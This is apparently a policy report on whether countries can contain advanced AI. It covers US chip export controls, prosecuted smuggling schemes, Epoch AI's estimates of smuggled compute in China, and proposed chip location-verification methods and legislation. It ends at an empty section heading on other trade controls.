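# Can a Country Contain Advanced AI Within Its Borders? Leakage, Circumvention and the Effect on Safety Cooperation

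## What it means to contain AI within a country's borders

In AI policy, containment means a state using its authority to keep AI capability inside its borders, outside them, or below a set level. The state may use an export law, an order to internet providers, a government purchasing rule or a criminal statute. In each case, one government acts on the people and companies within its reach, while people elsewhere go on building, selling and copying the same technology. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022. China has kept foreign internet companies out of its market for much longer. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed limits on what their own developers may build.

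### Models, weights and compute

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them. During training, software runs huge quantities of text or other data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the data, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next predictions. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Running the model means using the finished weights to compute a reply to a user's question. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help, given computers with enough memory to hold it.

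Training and running AI models both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips housed in data centres. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 6.4 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips. Egan also reports that the compute behind notable models was doubling roughly every five and a half months, while better algorithms were halving the compute needed for any given level of ability about every eight months. Training a frontier model therefore takes more and more compute, but matching the abilities of a frontier model from two years ago takes much less than it did then.

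Very few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia, an American designer, had about 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors in 2025, according to Egan. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured about 90% of the most advanced chips for American firms, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Newcomers cannot quickly acquire the equipment and experience that each step requires. A government with influence over these three companies can therefore restrict the supply of chips to most of the world, though no similar choke point exists for algorithms.

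### Three aims

The oldest aim of AI containment is to deny capability to a rival. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department added advanced computing chips and computers containing them to its list of goods that need an export licence. The rules also covered goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and the tools and American staff that Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rules mainly on military grounds, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and speed up military planning. It also cited human rights abuses.

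The US government has since both loosened and tightened these controls. Officials used to presume they would refuse export licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. In January 2026 they began judging applications case by case, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The chips first had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them there. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

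The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, traces how the controls spread from hardware to rented cloud computing and then to models. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American developer Anthropic, and the company shut off access to both, according to the technology writer Mike Masnick (2026). Chinese officials also discussed with leading firms during the summer whether to bar foreigners from the best Chinese models, The News International's *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (2026) reports.

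A second aim is to keep foreign systems out. The model is China's Great Firewall, which filters traffic at the country's internet borders. Together with restrictions on service providers, it drove out Google and Yahoo and shut out Facebook and Twitter (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*). A recent American order is much narrower. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their systems and buy no more of them. Officials cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). The order binds only government offices, so anyone else in the United States can still download DeepSeek's models, mostly for free.

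The third aim is restraint at home, which so far exists mainly as proposals. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly, including any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators have a bill with the same purpose.

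### Who wants barriers and who wants diffusion

Denying chips to China has support in both American parties. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced bipartisan bills to close loopholes, and the White House and industry were expected to object, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). The same month, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that selling China the best chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market harmed the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That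 argument does not depend on Huang's obvious commercial interest. Egan, who wants stricter enforcement against China, also wants Washington to supply other countries with compute somewhat below the frontier, because customers who cannot buy American may buy Chinese or build their own.

Governments that want less foreign AI have several motives, which Tanner and colleagues list as security, economic advantage, local language and law, and influence over international rules. They consider full self-sufficiency out of reach for almost any country, since minerals, chips, networks, data and talent all come from different places, and recommend managing dependence by using a range of suppliers and partners. Much "sovereign" AI is imported. Nvidia reportedly earned about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from selling it, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape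 of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. Their survey of such products found that most are built on foreign technology. They favour open-source AI because it keeps countries' options open, but it also spreads AI in the way that a policy of denial tries to prevent.

A different coalition supports restraining AI at home. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

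### Leakage, circumvention and four measures

Leakage is the passage of a controlled item across the barrier by any route, lawful or not. Circumvention is deliberate action to get around the barrier. The two overlap but are not the same, and neither is the same as breaking the law. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China were leakage, because controlled chips crossed the barrier, but they involved no circumvention.

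The Singapore-based company Megaspeed illustrates the other possibilities. It is suspected of diverting lawfully bought Nvidia chips to China, a forbidden destination, which would be circumvention and a crime. It also rents computing power to Chinese companies on chips that stay in Southeast Asian data centres. A Chinese firm that rents abroad because it cannot buy at home is also getting round the barrier, but American export rules long covered physical shipments of chips and left remote use largely unregulated. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule aimed at that gap until 16 November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

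No barrier stops everything, so a barrier is best judged by what share of the controlled thing gets through, how much delay and cost it adds, and who can still get past it, rather than by whether anything leaks.

Share is the easiest to define, at least for goods. For chips, it is the number that cross the border divided by either the number that would have crossed without restrictions or the total supply. Interpreting an estimate requires knowing which denominator it uses.

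Delay is closer to what supporters of chip controls say they want. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment in Wired-Gov, describes their purpose as slowing China down and giving American developers more time, and adds that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Egan's eight-month halving time gives a rough estimate of the delay. A rival that can get only a quarter of the compute an ability now requires would have to wait two halvings, or about 16 months. With a tenth of the compute, the wait would be about 27 months. This estimate assumes that the rival benefits fully from progress in algorithms, and it leaves out smuggling, rented compute and domestically made chips.

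Observed gaps between countries' AI models are hard to interpret. Egan notes that DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. That lag is short, but the delay caused by a barrier is the difference between the actual lag and the lag without the barrier, which nobody can observe. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was chip bans, not money.

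A barrier can force a country to pay a smuggler's mark-up, accept a worse substitute or build a whole new industry. China has put close to $100 billion into its state semiconductor fund. Such spending is a burden at first but may later make the barrier irrelevant. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls disrupted China's access to leading chips but clearly accelerated its drive for self-reliance. A barrier that does well on share this year can therefore do badly on delay over ten years.

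The last measure, who gets through, can reverse a conclusion based on the other three. The Commerce Department's stated reasons in 2022 were mainly military, so a control that kept nearly all chips out of China but let weapons laboratories have the rest would fail. A network block that determined users can evade may still stop most casual ones, and whether that counts as success depends on which group the government was worried about.

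### Goods leak by the unit, information by the copy

A chip can be in only one place at a time. If 10% of a controlled stock leaks, the rival has 10% of the goods, and getting another 10% will take as much work as the first. If inspectors halve the leak, they halve the rival's gain, so partial enforcement is worth something at every level.

A model's weights are a file that can be copied without removing the original. One successful theft or public release hands over the entire model, and further copies cost almost nothing, so containment fails even if a country stops 99 attempts out of 100. The same is true of a training method that one engineer can explain to another. Egan's case for controlling compute is that chips are physical and come through a narrow supply chain, while data and algorithms spread quickly by copying.

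The difference also affects the other two aims. The DeepSeek order had to cover third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology, because a copied model can be built into someone else's software. Restraint at home may similarly fail if even one unrestrained country builds a dangerous system. The legislation described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would therefore direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere.

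Some arithmetic shows how quickly the risk to information grows. Let *n* organisations hold the same secret, and let each have a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year. One holder keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*. If the holders are independent, all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and there are 50 holders, this comes to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The 1% is illustrative, not a measured rate.

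| Holders, each with a 1% yearly chance of a leak | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

If fifty warehouses hold equal stocks of chips, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing everything in it, the expected yearly loss is 1% of the chips. It would still be 1% with five warehouses or five hundred. But each additional holder of the secret makes its total loss more likely. To bring the yearly risk of losing the secret below 5% with 50 holders, each holder would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.1%.

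The contrast between weights and chips is not absolute. Stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them, and they lose value as better models appear. A partial leak of chips can matter a great deal once it reaches the number needed for a large training run. Ten per cent of a stock of two million chips would be 200,000, as many as xAI had in the cluster that trained Grok 4. A rival that wants only one such run may not need the other 90%, and the run would produce weights that can be copied like any other file.

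The independence assumption also leaves out that real holders differ in security and that a thief picks the weakest. If 49 holders each have a 0.1% risk of a leak and the fiftieth has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%, nearly all of it due to one organisation. The average risk per holder is only 0.7%, which would look reassuring on its own.

Holders also share software, cloud providers and suppliers, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once. With the same 1% risk per holder, the yearly chance of at least one leak falls from 39% to 1% if all 50 would leak together or not at all, and rises to 50% if leaks never coincide. Any figure in between is also possible. Shared flaws lower the chance in this calculation only because every holder has the same secret, so a second leak adds nothing to the first. If each holder guards a different model, a shared flaw can give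 away all of them at once.

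## Smuggled AI chips and attempts to track them

Smugglers can buy AI chips openly in the name of someone allowed to own them and lie about where the chips are going, so they seldom need to hide them from customs. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), large-scale smuggling probably takes two main forms. In one, small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing company outside China, have it order servers in bulk, and send some of them on to Chinese buyers.

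### How a diversion works

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. The men were linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

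A scheme of this kind needs a front company outside China that could plausibly order so much equipment. Prosecutors say the one in this case, which they call Company-1, could not store or use all the servers it was buying, and that most of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of how many chips smugglers have moved into China, includes these allegations.

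The front company then tells the seller who will use the goods, and where. False end-user papers get the shipment out of the country and help protect an honest or incurious seller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know that it intends to divert them. Sellers must still investigate warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the facts.

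Next, the goods pass through a country that can easily receive them. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), records from five American prosecutions describe legitimate-looking companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. CNAS reports that chip sellers in China have told journalists they label shipments as tea or toys. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say a network of third-party brokers moved the servers from Company-1 to China.

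Smuggled chips are sold fairly openly in China because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips under American export control. Epoch estimates that they resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million.

The conspirators may also have to deceive inspectors after the chips have gone. Prosecutors allege that in December 2025 Sun helped to stage "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department officer who had come to check equipment that was already in China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the dummies were non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

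How much of the $2.5 billion reached China is less clear. Epoch's researchers note that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, all from April and May 2025, although other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the total arrived.

### Charges, pleas and missing chips

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The charges against the other two remain allegations.

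Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count.

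Two more cases followed in late summer and autumn of 2026. On 24 August, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. They described a senior Nvidia manager, surnamed Zhang, as the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 of the company's B300 servers. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

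On 1 October American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian server business Earthmade Computer, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of export-controlled servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) refers to false paperwork and shipments through third countries, which *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) names as Malaysia and Singapore. The servers allegedly contained A100 and H100 data-centre chips, along with RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, which Nvidia sells for gaming.

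| Case | Scale | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Sun has pleaded guilty; Liaw and Chang face charges |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Under American scrutiny |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Nine people charged |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested and indicted |
| Hao Global, an earlier American case | 1,776 H100 chips | Plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China |

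The front company can also be in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some American companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. American officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks against smuggling (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

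### Epoch AI's estimate

Investigators see only part of the trade, so Epoch's researchers built two models to estimate how much compute smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. One is based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, and the other on chips on sale in China. Neither includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The researchers measured compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed. In their tables, a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

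The diversion model starts from a list of public allegations, drawn from indictments and journalism, that total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so almost nine-tenths of the total comes from two cases. If Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China, the total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

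Epoch discounts these allegations before using them. It assumes that between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips did. It then subtracts about another 20% for inaccurate reporting in general. The middle of each range gives a total of roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents after these discounts.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch's central value is 25%, and 150,000 divided by 0.25 is 600,000. Epoch's full simulation, which draws thousands of random values from each range instead of using only the central values, has a median of about 530,000.

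Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch's researchers drew on the rates for tax evasion, which they put at 25%, and corporate fraud, which they put at 33%. They argue that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. They give a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The two ranges have nearly the same median, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but it does affect the lowest plausible total of smuggled chips.

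| Share of smuggling detected | Total if 150,000 H100-equivalents have come to light | Total if 200,000 have come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 333,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 | 250,000 |

Confirming another 50,000 H100-equivalents would raise every total by a third. Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% would multiply the total by eight, and Epoch concedes that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between those two rates.

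The resale model avoids this problem by working from the Chinese market, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips a month later. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, taken from CNAS, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer journalists were tracking sellers. It uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller.

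Multiplying the midpoints of the two 2024 ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, gives a market of about 118,000 chips. A few very large sellers can make the total much higher. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of hardware during the months in 2025 when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Epoch therefore raises the upper limit on sales per seller for that period. It also assumes that about 82% of chips go through dealers whom journalists could find, so it scales up the total to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

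The resale model has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion model's interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model, and gets a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined interval is narrower than either original interval partly because averaging independent draws cancels some of their errors. This is justified only to the extent that the errors are independent. The two models share several cases and rely on much the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

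Epoch puts the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total compute. The 282,000 chips publicly alleged to have been smuggled equal about a quarter of those China bought legally or made at home, which implies a lawful stock of about 1.1 million. Adding the 660,000 gives a total of nearly 1.8 million, of which 37% is smuggled. The smuggled share would be about 20% at the low end of the interval and close to 60% at the high end.

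### How other estimates compare

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, used that estimate to project volumes for 2025. Epoch's researchers compared both figures with their own results.

| Median estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch |
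|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates are fairly close on the number of chips but differ more on computing power, because Epoch assumes a newer mix of chips. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation, in line with a Financial Times investigation that found the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market.

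The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because two of them rely on the third. ChinaTalk's projection starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale model takes its seller numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the typical seller, all three would be wrong in the same direction. As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024 and found 132 listings for controlled chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

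CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up a much smaller share of China's compute than Epoch did. Its median estimate for 2024 was 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch's estimate of one third covers all of China's compute up to the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that smuggling, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled from 2024 to 2025. Tighter controls caused part of that growth. When the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers lost a legal source that had supplied about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and smuggling became more profitable.

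### Small orders from sensitive buyers

C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Its totals are much smaller than Epoch's. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. They bought the chips through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

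C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention by name, over a short period, so the real volume is surely larger, as it says. Its records also identify some of the buyers. Most of these institutions had ties to China's government and defence industry. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip controls, is small. Its budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote in June 2025. About $55 million of that went to enforcement, which covered everything from machine tools to sanctions on Russia. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked for $313 million for the bureau for 2026 and $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would leave it short of resources.

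### Tracking chips after the sale

Export controls have traditionally focused on the sale. Avellar and Grunewald assess several ways of checking where chips are after they are sold, and favour those that private companies can carry out alongside the bureau.

On-site inspection is the most direct method. An inspector visits the data centre and compares the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the records. The staged visit in the Supermicro case shows how this can fail, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that machines work and to check the credentials of the people who meet them. A stronger test is to have a running chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key. But inspectors also need to know which chips should be there, and the bureau's records generally list shipments, not current stock.

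If inspectors can pick chips at random from a full list, they do not need to see many to catch a large diversion. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a company's chips is missing. The chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

About 37% of the chips Megaspeed imported are reportedly unaccounted for. With that many missing, inspectors who checked a random sample of ten would have a 99% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, they would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Both figures assume that the owner cannot pass off substitutes.

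Avellar and Grunewald suggest inspecting chips without a visit, by requiring the owner to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. Inspection by video is cheaper than a visit, but a dishonest operator could stage the video or fake it with AI.

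Shipping records are easier to collect. An auditor follows a sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre using invoices, bills of lading, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents and chips become hard to trace once foreign resellers are involved. The method would mainly catch careless or inexperienced smugglers.

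Location checks by signal delay rely on physics. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its built-in key. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes *t* seconds to come back, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. That would rule out mainland China if the server were in Singapore, but not if it were in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a much faster reply to show that the chip was still in Vietnam.

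A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one is inconclusive because networks add delays. The verifier must therefore accept some slow replies to avoid repeatedly accusing honest owners. A smuggler can exploit that tolerance by running a chip in a forbidden country and relaying its replies over a fast line through an approved site. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond of tolerance hides about 100 kilometres of fibre.

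They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the signal bypasses the owner's computers and the public internet. In their simulation, the slowest acceptable reply over an ordinary 5G connection took about 39 milliseconds longer than the fastest, a gap that could hide a relay of up to 3,900 kilometres. A specially configured low-latency connection cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. The simulation included only one chip per cell, and the design would require new hardware and a private 5G cell at every approved site.

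A simpler, internet-based version of chip tracking is much closer to use. Researchers have a rudimentary prototype working on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But Nvidia's existing tracking service is optional, and the owner can switch it off.

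Delay checks cannot find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply. A smuggler could also take over one of the trusted servers. A chip that stays in an approved data centre passes every location test even when a Chinese company is using it over the internet. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 addresses this gap by other means. Avellar and Grunewald recommend running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when a chip stops responding or its replies look wrong.

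### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, would require some form of tracking. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms the date and describes the bill as "ordered reported", meaning the committee sent it to the full House. Statements that the bill has "passed" refer to this committee vote.

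Supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026 that it and two other export control bills were set to be included in the Senate version. The full House passed its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). By mid-October the Senate version had cleared the Armed Services Committee but not the full Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

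In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still only a candidate for inclusion in the defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support was significant, but the Act was not law at that point.

The committee's text is also looser than many descriptions of it. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording that requires chips to have "mechanisms that implement location verification". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the committee approved, which instead requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. Periodic inspections or location signals would qualify, and the Congressional Budget Office lists legal attestations as another possibility.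 The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. The Supermicro allegations make that a serious weakness. The budget office expects the bill to require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, costing $12 million through 2031. It also expects the bill to lead to penalties for "very few additional people and entities".

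The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking is probably feasible, since Nvidia is already building a version of it. The harder problem is making it withstand an owner who wants to cheat.

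Other opponents object to the bills themselves. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wants Congress to leave them out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. The Chinese embassy in Washington has warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains.

### Do leaky controls still constrain China?

CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling "significantly undermines" American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. That is hard to dispute if a third of China's compute is smuggled. But China remains far behind, according to Epoch's figures. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock, roughly as much as xAI alone had. Even including smuggled chips, China had roughly 8% of the world total.

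*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, which can be used to convert smuggled compute into time saved. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling raises China's stock from about 1.1 million to 1.8 million, a factor of 1.6. That is about two-thirds of a halving, so smuggling would have saved China roughly five months. The low end of Epoch's interval gives two to three months, and the high end about ten. The calculation assumes that ability depends on a country's total compute. If algorithms progress faster, the time saved would be shorter.

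Totals can also mislead because training a frontier model requires many chips working together. Someone who buys 200 or 300 at a time, as one Chinese dealer described, cannot easily assemble a large cluster. By contrast, the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme were equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, roughly a fifth of xAI's total compute. Stopping a few large diversions may therefore slow frontier training more than stopping the same number of chips in small shipments.

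Prices are mixed evidence of how scarce chips are in China. Large mark-ups suggest that buyers have trouble getting enough, but CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, at least of the chips then in use. CNAS also found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The rest needed foreign hardware, whether bought before the controls, under licence or from smugglers. How quickly Chinese-made chips reduce this reliance on foreign hardware will matter more in the long run than any single smuggling ring.

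US licensing decisions now affect China's supply of AI chips about as much as smuggling does. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-family chips under licence, roughly the value of the whole alleged Supermicro scheme. The US government at least knows who the licensed buyers are and can stop approving sales to them.

Who buys smuggled chips may matter more for the controls' military purpose than how many are smuggled. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. The universities in C4ADS's records bought only dozens of chips, too few to train a frontier model but enough for many kinds of defence research. Even if the United States stopped 90% of smuggling, buyers like these could probably still get what they needed.

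## What other trade controls show about rerouting and substitution

Estimates of chip smuggling rest largely on indictments and journalists' counts of sellers. Economists who study other trade controls often have customs records. Some of the most detailed come from Russia, where researchers can follow individual shipments before and after Western countries banned thousands of exports in 2022. A country can get around such a ban by rerouting, which means importing the same goods through a third country, or by substitution, which means replacing them with similar goods from another maker, abroad or at home.

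### Finding evasion in trade records

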